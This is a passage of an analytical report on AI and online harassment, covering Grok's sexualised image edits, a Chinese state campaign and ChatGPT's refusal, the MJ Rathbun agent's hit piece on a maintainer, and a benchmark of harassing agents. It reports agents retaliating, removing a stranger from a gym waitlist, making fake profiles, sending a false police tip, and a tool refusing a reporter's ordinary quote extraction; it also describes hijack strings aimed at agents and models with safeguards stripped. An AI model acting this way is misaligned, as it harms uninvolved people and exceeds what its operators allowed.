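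Most of the surge, but not all of it, therefore came after Musk's posts. X had introduced the editing feature two days before he posted. CCDH counted about 4.6 million images from 29 December onwards and the Times counted more than 4.4 million from 31 December onwards, which leaves up to 200,000 for 29 and 30 December. That would be well over half of the images in the Times's "before" period. If so, use of Grok had already grown several times over when Musk posted, and then grew perhaps another fivefold. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one organisation's rounded total from another's.

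Musk's account is so large that his posts very likely showed the feature to many people who had not heard of it, and made using it look like harmless fun. But a new feature that produces startling pictures might have spread quickly anyway, especially once newspapers began covering it. Nobody has compared Musk's followers with other users, so the share of the surge that Musk caused is unknown. As for Musk's motive, French prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March Le Monde report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

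### What the January restrictions changed

X restricted Grok twice within a week. It first limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, while Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates it to 9 January, perhaps because of time zones. On 14 January X added technical limits on using Grok to undress people in images, and said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes.

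| | After the paywall | After the limits on content |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | Far fewer images, from paying users only | Mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| Grok's website and app | Website still open to anyone, without a login | Still made sexual images in private |

The paywall reduced the number of images "significantly", according to Conger and colleagues, who give no figure in their text. The paywall may not have changed what the remaining users asked for. The second restriction was closer to a refusal because Grok stopped carrying out a particular kind of request from anyone, though the restriction was narrow at first, as the leotards show.

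This before-and-after test is fairly good evidence that restrictions can quickly reduce public image abuse. It is less useful for comparing the two restrictions, because the second came within a week of the first. Several governments had also begun investigations by then, so some users may have stopped out of fear, and others may have lost interest.

CIR found that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana were far less visibly abused than Grok. ChatGPT filters prompts before it makes an image, and Nano Banana prohibits explicit content. The filters probably helped, but neither tool published pictures in strangers' conversations, and misuse of a private tool is harder to see. Marwick told The New York Times that most guardrails were "more like a lazy traffic cop than a firm barrier".

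The restrictions also left other ways to make such images. Shortly after the paywall, a CIR employee used Grok's website to edit a childhood photo of themselves to show them in a bikini, without showing any identification. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two methods that users had discovered for making sexual images of children with Grok. Users who moved from X to the website could continue in private, but it is unknown how many did. The move would still make harassment slightly harder, because a user would have to save the picture and post it to reach the target.

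Blocking new images does not remove existing ones. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit generated content was still available on Grok's platform.

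### X's position and the investigations

X at first put the responsibility on users. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), its safety team warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In mid-January the company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports a narrower promise, that Grok would stop undressing real people where this is illegal.

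Punishing users is possible, since CIR found location data for many of the most active accounts, and payment details make users easier to trace. But punishment comes after the target has seen the image. xAI could have prevented many of the images, but seems to have put few people on the task. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report on internal documents, which suggested that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

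Ofcom, the British regulator, has moved slowly. It opened its case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as still open, with no provisional finding against X. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes get past X's age checks and reach pornography, but this problem was unrelated to Grok and X had fixed it. If Ofcom decides that X broke the law, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, banning Grok within days.

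The European Commission was still investigating in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three assessments so far mentioned Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law already required X to include Grok, and that a platform should not be free to leave out a service it has integrated.

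### What image-abuse laws cover

In Britain, sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent is a crime, even if AI generated the image. CIR explains that the law covers exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks, including those visible through underwear or through transparent or wet clothing. CCDH's definition also includes ordinary swimwear, so some of its three million images may be legal in Britain even if the person shown never agreed to them.

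British law also treats the same image differently depending on where a user makes it. The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom power over X, where other people can see the images. It does not let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The January restrictions left that service open. In September, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

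The EU has now gone further and banned AI nudification tools. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, so it is too early for evidence of its effects. Because it targets the tools themselves, it could help with images that people make in private. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones against X. Both new rules and enforcement could be necessary, since the Digital Services Act covers platforms and an app that only produces images may not be one.

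Laws about images could have covered the fake pornography in the attack on Collective Shout, but not the threats, the published addresses or the number of people taking part. A review of Australia's Online Safety Act recommended defining "volumetric attacks", in which the volume of messages is part of the harm. In April 2026 the government declined to support that recommendation.

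## A Chinese state harassment operation and what ChatGPT's refusal changed

Many of the people who made sexualised images with Grok were probably acting on impulse, so a small obstacle could stop them, but an organisation with paid staff can look for another tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the clearest example. It describes a ChatGPT account that the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked for help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. In October 2025 the user also asked for help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign seems to have gone ahead.

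### What the status reports described

According to one status report, 300 operators worked on these campaigns in the user's province, and there were similar teams elsewhere in China, according to others. Together, the teams supposedly ran thousands of accounts and had posted tens of thousands of times on more than 300 foreign platforms and millions of times on Chinese ones.

The reports listed over 100 tactics. Some, such as insults and the publication of personal details, also occur in ordinary pile-ons. Others needed staff time or police powers. Operators said they had posted abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also claimed to have made dozens of accounts with his name and picture, so that people who searched for him would find the fakes. Complaints against other dissidents sometimes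 included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. Attacks that rely on complaints don't need a crowd, because they work through the platform's own moderation.

Operators also forged US county court documents and sent them to a platform to get content taken down, though they apparently never finished the attempt. Some posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, who seems to have lived in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Others tried to smear three dissidents by linking them all to a sex scandal. Inside China, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters as if someone else had made them.

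### Which claims matched real events

OpenAI's investigators searched the public internet for traces of what the user described.

| Claim in the status reports | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the activist Jie Lijian | Voice of America had reported such a rumour spreading in August 2023, and an X account posted an obituary that month |
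| Operators got Hui Bo's account restricted and surrounded it with imitations | X had restricted the account by 29 November 2025, and imitations came up first in a search |
| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts imitated Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| A website published personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same unusual name existed, and OpenAI had exposed it in 2024 |
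| Operators forged court documents and posed as immigration officials | No public trace |

A match between what the user described and activity found online shows that the activity happened, but not that the user's colleagues did it. The fake obituary had been in the news in 2023, so an official who wanted to impress superiors could have claimed credit for other people's work. The match with the Takaichi campaign is stronger evidence, because the user named a rare hashtag at about the time it first appeared, when hardly anyone had seen it.

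CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* reports evidence of only one account, so the staffing figures come from a single official's paperwork. OpenAI acknowledges that it can neither prove nor disprove all of the claims.

### How much engagement the posts drew

The posts drew little engagement. In one update, the user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. An official reporting to superiors had no obvious reason to understate the engagement.

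In the branching model, R was probably close to zero for most of these posts, as it was in the Twitch raids. The operators supplied nearly all the participants themselves, so most of the activity was staffed harassment rather than a cascade.

But engagement is a poor measure of what dissidents went through. The user described a campaign in which more than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments about one pro-Taiwan X account and sent its owner terrorist images by private message. The owner would see all of this even if nobody else did. The status reports also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Investigators couldn't check this, but they found that three of the main targets, including Hui Bo, still had active X accounts at the end of November 2025.

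Another case in the same report suggests that the operators lacked accounts with large followings. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets in one batch, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular received over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular received 57, on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The sample is only six tweets, each with different text, but the result fits the evidence on hubs. Persuading one large account to repeat a smear could easily do more for a state operation than thousands of posts from accounts with few followers.

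### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, after Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. She became Japan's first female prime minister at around that time. The plan had six elements:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents
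- stirring up anger over the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user paused. At the end of October, the user returned and asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five elements but not Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

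Investigators found the hashtag in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links. One X account that used it had previously posted only nine replies, all in January, to the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li". This connects the campaign to the harassment of dissidents, but only through one account.

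Hardly anyone saw the posts. By 28 November no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and the tweets typically had no engagement. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so some posts may have disappeared before investigators looked for them.

### What the refusal changed

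The operators went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. None of the Takaichi posts that investigators found appeared to come from OpenAI's models. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the company thinks the operators probably used Chinese models on their own computers. Some AI was certainly involved, since one Pixiv user had labelled four of their five cartoons as AI-generated. But the ChatGPT user had worked out the plan's six elements before asking for help, so they may not have needed a model for the planning.

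The campaign more likely failed because nearly 200 accounts were removed and no large account repeated its message than because ChatGPT refused to help. The same organisation's other posts mostly failed too, and nobody reports a refusal for those. The refusal might have made the campaign slightly less effective. In November the operators seem to have replaced their hashtag with one in more natural Japanese, which ChatGPT could have suggested at the start, but better wording would have made little difference to a video with only four views.

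The refusal was also narrow. ChatGPT declined to plan the campaign, but the user did use it to edit status reports on other harassment. The editing wasn't itself harassment, but it saved the staff some time. A provider doesn't have to allow such editing to learn from the reports, because it can record a prompt whether or not the model answers it. A stronger reason to allow it is that a user who is constantly refused will leave, and the provider will then see nothing more, although this user left for only about two weeks.

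The records probably mattered more than the refusal. Without them, an investigator would have found a few unpopular memes and had little reason to connect them with a fake obituary from 2023. The discovery depended on an official pasting sensitive reports into a foreign company's product. Russian operators did much the same, according to Bot Mutiny's October article *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior.

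All of this is OpenAI's account of its own safeguards. The company chose which cases to publish, and a story in which its model refuses and its investigators expose the culprit makes it look good. The public posts support the claim that a campaign took place, but outsiders can't see the prompts, the refusal or how many similar requests ChatGPT fulfilled. In laboratory tests of refusal, researchers can at least put the same request to several models.

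### What bans can and can't reach

OpenAI banned the account, so the user could no longer use it to edit with ChatGPT. If the status reports are accurate, at least 299 other operators in the province could continue as before. The ban also could not affect the operation's social media accounts, which the platforms control.

A ban also has no effect on a model that runs on the operators' own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately. The developer then receives no prompts and has no account to close. According to one of the user's monthly reports, the province's teams had tried two such language models from China, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, as well as the image-recognition model YOLOv8. OpenAI could not confirm this. The status reports described using AI to monitor and profile targets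 as well as to translate and write posts, so losing ChatGPT would not affect most of that work.

Publishing the findings can help platforms search for related accounts, but exposure has not ended these operations. In August 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage, a large network of fake accounts, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In May 2024, OpenAI exposed the website with dissidents' personal details and linked it to the same network. The Takaichi campaign began more than a year later.

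### Later cases in 2026

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Both mainly spread criticism of American technology policy but also targeted dissidents.

The first group probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. It asked ChatGPT for short insults against Li Ying, and the models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The second group included a user who called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. This group generated large batches of short comments in Chinese, some of them meant to harass dissidents, and OpenAI mentions no refusal. The wording could explain the difference, since a model can recognise an insult to a named person more easily than one bland comment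 out of hundreds. Most of the posts investigators found from these groups drew little or no engagement.

OpenAI does not allow access from China, so both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Their reason for doing so is unknown. They would have had little reason to take the trouble if free Chinese models worked just as well for the purpose, which suggests that losing access to ChatGPT hinders operators at least somewhat. But they may simply have been used to ChatGPT.

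Other reports from 2026 contain less about attacks on individuals. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes political propaganda, including fake leaked documents aimed mainly at Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence and surveillance operations that used its model Claude, among other kinds of misuse. Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable, not typical. The same probably applies to OpenAI's cases, so threat reports are a bad guide to how often people use language models for harassment or how often the models refuse.

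### Detecting coordinated replies

Platforms can look for coordinated accounts without knowing whether a model wrote the posts, or which one. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, using 43 datasets that Twitter released between 2018 and 2021, each from a state-backed operation it had removed. The accounts had sent 17.9 million replies to people outside the operations. The researchers counted a tweet as targeted if it received at least five direct replies from these accounts, which left 96,041 tweets by 15,016 targets.

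Most of the attacks were small. The median targeted tweet drew eight coordinated replies, and the median target had only one such tweet, but 54 tweets drew more than 1,000 replies each. The targets had a median of 22,540 followers. The researchers looked up targets' occupations for two campaigns. In the Serbian campaign, they identified 102 journalists, 99 state officials, 76 news organisations and 43 politicians. News organisations, journalists and officials were also the most common types of target in the Egyptian campaign. The Serbian accounts also posted praise for President Aleksandar Vučić and his party, so these figures cover coordinated replies in general, not only harassment.

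Pote and colleagues then built two classifiers. The first detects targeted tweets, mainly from how many likes, retweets and answers their replies receive. The second detects the coordinated accounts among those that replied, mainly from how similar their replies are to other people's. The classifiers scored 0.88 and 0.97 respectively on AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing would score 0.5.

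The 0.97 comes from a test in which half of the accounts were coordinated. In the real data, fewer than 1% were (7,670 of about 880,000). In the balanced test, the classifier caught 92% of the coordinated accounts, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were coordinated, so it wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary users. At that rate, it would flag about 60,000 ordinary users in the real data along with 7,000 coordinated accounts. A version that the researchers tested on the real mix wrongly flagged far fewer ordinary users. It caught 72% of the coordinated accounts, and 70% of the accounts it flagged were coordinated. That could help moderators choose which accounts to examine, but it is not accurate enough for automatic bans, and the researchers call for human checks.

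The account classifier usually worked on campaigns it had not seen in training, although the version trained on Serbia did badly elsewhere. The tweet classifier did poorly on unfamiliar campaigns, mostly scoring between 0.36 and 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines the share of targeted tweets caught with the share of flags that are correct. Labelling every tweet as targeted would score about 0.67, because about half of the test tweets were targeted.

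X's restrictions on data prevented the researchers from testing either classifier on live attacks. The datasets also end in 2021, before operators could easily have a language model word every reply differently. Rewording alone may not defeat the classifier, because it compares the meaning of replies and not just their wording. It would still rate fifty paraphrases of one accusation as similar, but might not if each reply made a different accusation.

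## The AI agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. Its operator later said that nobody had told it to. Most of the evidence comes from Shambaugh himself, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and three follow-up posts.

### The rejection, the attack and the apology

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. The maintainers had been receiving a lot of poor AI-generated code, so they required a human who understood the changes to take responsibility for every new contribution. In the second week of February, the agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, proposed a small speed improvement. Shambaugh had written up the task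 as practice for beginners, which took him longer than making the fix would have. He recognised the account as an AI agent and closed the proposal.

The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past code contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It linked to the post in a comment on the closed proposal. In the post, the agent described the rejection as prejudice against AI, accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy and of protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

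The agent later apologised in the GitHub discussion and in another blog post. Longterm Wiki quotes it as calling its earlier response "inappropriate and personal". The agent kept proposing code to other projects. On 12 February Shambaugh published his own account, which spread widely, and about six days after the attack the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

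### How the operator set it up

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The operator kept the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from their personal files, and gave it its own accounts. They switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Neither the operator nor Shambaugh has said which model wrote the attack.

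The operator told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent scheduled its own reminders to check for mentions on GitHub and reply to them. The operator also told it to blog often and document its dealings with people on GitHub, because reading a blog was easier than receiving messages. These instructions covered writing a post about the rejection, but not attacking Shambaugh.

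The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says that after the attack drew complaints, they wrote only "you should act more professional".

At the start of each session, OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions. A section headed "Don't stand down" told the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The file also told the agent not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh notes that the file contains none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training. The file probably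 made the attack more likely, but nobody has run the same model with a milder file to see whether it reacts differently.

The operator may not have written all of the agent's personality file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to revise its own personality, and the operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared.

### Whether the agent acted alone

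Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave his own odds for each.

| Explanation | Main evidence for it | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | Activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours; long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written by hand; the operator's account | 75% |
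| The operator ordered or approved it | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and waited days to come forward | 20% |
| A person wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand, and posed as an agent | Nobody had documented an attack like this before, and people often pose as agents elsewhere | 5% |

The 59-hour run lasted from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into the run and the apology later in the run. The run is good evidence that software was operating the account, which makes the third explanation unlikely. It barely helps distinguish the first two, because an operator could have ordered the attack in one sentence and left the agent to do the rest.

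The personality file is also weaker evidence than it looks. The operator and the agent each published a copy, and the two match except that the agent's lacks the last few lines. But the operator could post to the agent's blog, so one person might have produced both copies. Shambaugh also counts the apology and the absence of further attacks as evidence against the operator having been a troll, but a troll alarmed by the publicity might have done the same.

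Sources disagree about whether the attack stayed online. Shambaugh says it was still up after the apology, which suggests to him that nobody was supervising the agent. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* says the agent deleted it, and Longterm Wiki says somebody removed or renamed it.

Pixel Envy was also sceptical of the story, and thought a mixture of generated text and human intervention was likely. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that the public information could not show whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Both were published before the operator came forward, but the operator's statement doesn't settle the question, because it was anonymous and the operator had a reason to play down their part. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested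 that the operator was role-playing through the agent and took its rejection personally. The reader thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts to be its own work.

Shambaugh's 75% is a judgement rather than a calculation. It includes the possibility that the operator wrote a combative personality file and then paid little attention to what the agent did with it, so it does not mean a 75% chance that the operator was blameless. He thinks the operator most likely supplied some of the lines and the agent added others. That seems reasonable, though the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in the exact odds.

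### Whether it became a pile-on

In Marwick's model, a cascade begins with an accusation. The agent made one, but it is much less clear that a crowd then joined the attack. Accounts with large audiences mostly shared the target's version of events. Willison (2026), a widely read programming blogger, linked to Shambaugh's post under its original title, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and according to Longterm Wiki, that post reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. The discussion of the code proposal grew to more than 180 comments before the maintainers locked it.

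Many of these people turned on the agent. According to readers of Shambaugh's blog, some filled the agent's GitHub pages with text meant to hijack it or make its model stop working. The operator complained about "the mob". Some people also mocked Shambaugh, including under his own posts, but nobody has counted how many attacked him or traced whether they drew in others. On the available evidence, one account's attack set off a large argument, and any pile-on was at least as much against the agent and its operator as against Shambaugh.

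Shambaugh's rebuttal probably exposed far more people to the accusation than the agent's blog did. In the Taylor Swift example, rebuttals could add attackers by spreading a claim to people willing to believe it, but Shambaugh's rebuttal also explained who had made the accusation and why. He had unusual advantages, since he understood how OpenClaw worked and had time to reply the same day. Another target who found such a post a month later, while applying for a job, might not have been able to do the same.

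### Did a quarter of commenters side with the agent?

Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual", but the next day he wrote that it had been effective, because about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* changed this to roughly a quarter of the people who commented.

The original claim is narrower and quite weak. Shambaugh did not publish a count, describe a sample or explain what he meant by siding with the agent. Someone who wrote "if the code was good, merge it" might disagree with Matplotlib's policy without believing anything the agent had written about Shambaugh's character. One person can also leave ten comments, and the target of an attack may notice or remember hostile comments more easily than others.

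He also observed that support for the agent generally appeared where people had linked directly to its blog, and not where they had read his post or the full discussion. If he is right, the version of the story that a large account shares could determine which side its followers attack. But people who already disliked the Matplotlib policy may have been more likely to share the agent's post, so the difference might come from who was in each discussion. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning readers to see either the agent's post or his.

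### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the attack and quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written. The article attributed these bland remarks about trust and online communities to his blog. Shambaugh had not spoken to the site.

Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, said he had been ill and rushing to add material from Shambaugh's post to an existing draft. He tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The tool refused to process the post, which Edwards attributed to the post's description of harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and mistook ChatGPT's paraphrases for Shambaugh's words.

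The refusal did nothing to protect Shambaugh, the target of the attack. It stopped a tool from copying out his words, and the reporter switched to another model, which misquoted him. The main failure was still that nobody checked the quotations against the blog.

Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, later published an apology. The false quotations added errors to the public record but did not repeat the agent's accusations as the site's own view. There is no sign that the agent had anything to do with them. Shambaugh notes that readers knew which publication to blame for the quotations and could press it for a correction, while the agent's operator was still anonymous.

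### Labelling and tracing agents

Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners, hold those owners liable and require platforms to enforce this. Labelling would have changed little in his case, because MJ Rathbun's website already said it wasn't a real person. The label did help him know that the post did not come from an obsessive human who might come to his home. A label could also help readers judge an accusation, but an operator who wants to deceive people will leave it off.

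Tracing an agent to its operator is harder, because anyone can run OpenClaw without registering. Shambaugh considered it impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent is using. That is probably true for a private person, but a court might do better, since GitHub and any paid model provider are likely to have login or payment records. An agent's own claim about who operates it is not enough. In March an agent on Wikipedia volunteered a name for its operator, but The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* points out that an agent could disclose a real identity against the site's rules or make one up.

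Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School suggests giving agents something like a dog collar, which identifies the owner. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he describes a bank's website refusing entry to any agent that can't identify its owner, or a shop letting agents browse but not buy. GitHub could similarly require a verified person behind each agent account, while keeping the name private unless the agent did harm. Privacy matters even for an operator who has behaved badly. Shambaugh found clues to where his attacker's operator lived but withheld them to avoid starting a witch hunt. Publishing the operator's name could easily have caused a pile-on larger than anything the agent achieved.

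Platform duties might have been the most practical of these proposals, because GitHub hosted the agent's account, its blog and the discussion it was arguing in. Suspending the account would have removed the attack and the agent's main way of working, although the operator could have opened another. Shambaugh argued that no central company could shut such agents down, which is true of the software. He asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a record.

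### Making operators liable

The operator said they had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared. In an Undark (2026) essay, a bioethicist calls this kind of defence "responsibility laundering" and warns that granting AI legal personhood would make it easier. Weinstock thinks, though, that some form of legal status for agents may become necessary, because long chains of agents could leave no person to sue. He gives Shambaugh's case as an example of an agent without an owner, but that agent had an owner who was anonymous.

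Courts have begun to deal with related questions. In August, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that under federal hacking law, the person using an agent, not the agent itself, accesses a computer (Masnick and Moody, 2026). Deciding which person did so is the difficult part. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims in its AI search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own words (Moody, 2026). Neither ruling involved a personal agent defaming a stranger, but both make it harder to argue that the software alone is responsible.

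Liability could still make operators more careful. The agent reported comments to its operator, who told it not to ask. An operator who expected to pay damages might have required approval before the agent published anything about a named person. Reviewing the post would have taken a minute or two and given the operator a chance to stop the attack. Liability would not help against an operator who wanted the attack to happen or expected never to be found.

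### What providers could have seen

Rotating between providers makes it harder for any one company to notice a pattern over several days. But to write the post, a model needed some information about the rejection and Shambaugh, and it probably also received the personality file. If one provider received all of this, it could have recognised a personal attack even without seeing the agent's earlier work. The operator has not released the logs that would show how the agent divided the task. As in the Chinese case, providers can't monitor models that run on an operator's own computer.

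A provider can also be slow to act even when it can see everything its model does. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Anthropic ran this test itself, so it had far better access to the model's activity than any provider had to MJ Rathbun's.

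### The search for other cases

The closest later case is the Wikipedia agent TomWikiAssist, which also ran on OpenClaw and used Claude. Editors identified it in early March and blocked it for running an unapproved bot. One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding. The agent then wrote a formal complaint accusing an editor of harassment and of calling it a slur, "clanker". It also published a blog post that portrayed the editors as hostile but called the block fair.

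This second agent's operator admitted that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), so the agent may not have retaliated on its own. The Wikipedian reports that the stop string worked once and then failed, and that an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The case makes it somewhat more plausible that MJ Rathbun's operator did more than they said.

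In two other incidents, agents harmed strangers without harassing them. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that removed another person from a gym's waiting list, although its user had only asked for a place in a class. In February, the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) described an agent that made a fake profile with a real person's photographs. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog wrote that she deleted a social media page after a stalker set 300 bots on her, but there is no way to check the story or to tell whether language models ran the accounts.

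On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked for examples of agents used for harassment and asked whether anyone was collecting them. Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's post and expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common. The AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page is a partial collection that includes the Shambaugh case alongside other kinds of harm, such as malicious add-ons that steal data.

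The shortage of examples suggests that public attacks by openly declared agents are still rare. It is much weaker evidence that private attacks, or attacks by agents that pass as people, are rare. The Hacker News user japhyr pointed out that an agent could do the same research on a maintainer and then privately email the person's colleagues or employer.

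## Experiments on harassing and coordinated AI agents

Public attacks like MJ Rathbun's are too rare to show how readily AI agents harass people or how well they could do it as a group. Experiments provide more evidence. In some, researchers tell a model to attack somebody and record whether it complies, which gives fairly clear answers for the models tested. In others, many agents interact on a network with few or no people, and the results are much harder to apply to a real pile-on.

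### Whether models harass when told to

In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark. They generated harassing conversations from real Twitter and Instagram posts and used them as openings for exchanges of up to ten turns between two agents. One agent played a harasser with an explicit goal, and the other played the target. A separate language model classified each turn as a refusal or as one of eight kinds of harassment, such as insults, threats and sexual harassment.

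The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both now well out of date. They compared the ordinary models with versions whose safeguards they had removed.

| Model | Success rate for harassment | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, ordinary | 39% | 25% |
| Gemini, safeguards removed | 99% | 5% |
| Llama, ordinary | 64% | 11% |
| Llama, safeguards removed | 97% | 1% |

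The two columns don't add up to 100% because a conversation can contain both harassment and a refusal, or neither.

The first message matters most in a pile-on because many participants write only once. Llama's safeguards made almost no difference to first messages. About 41% of the ordinary model's first turns contained insults, compared with 42% after the researchers removed the safeguards. By the fifth turn, the share had fallen to 13% for the ordinary model and risen to 68% for the version without safeguards.

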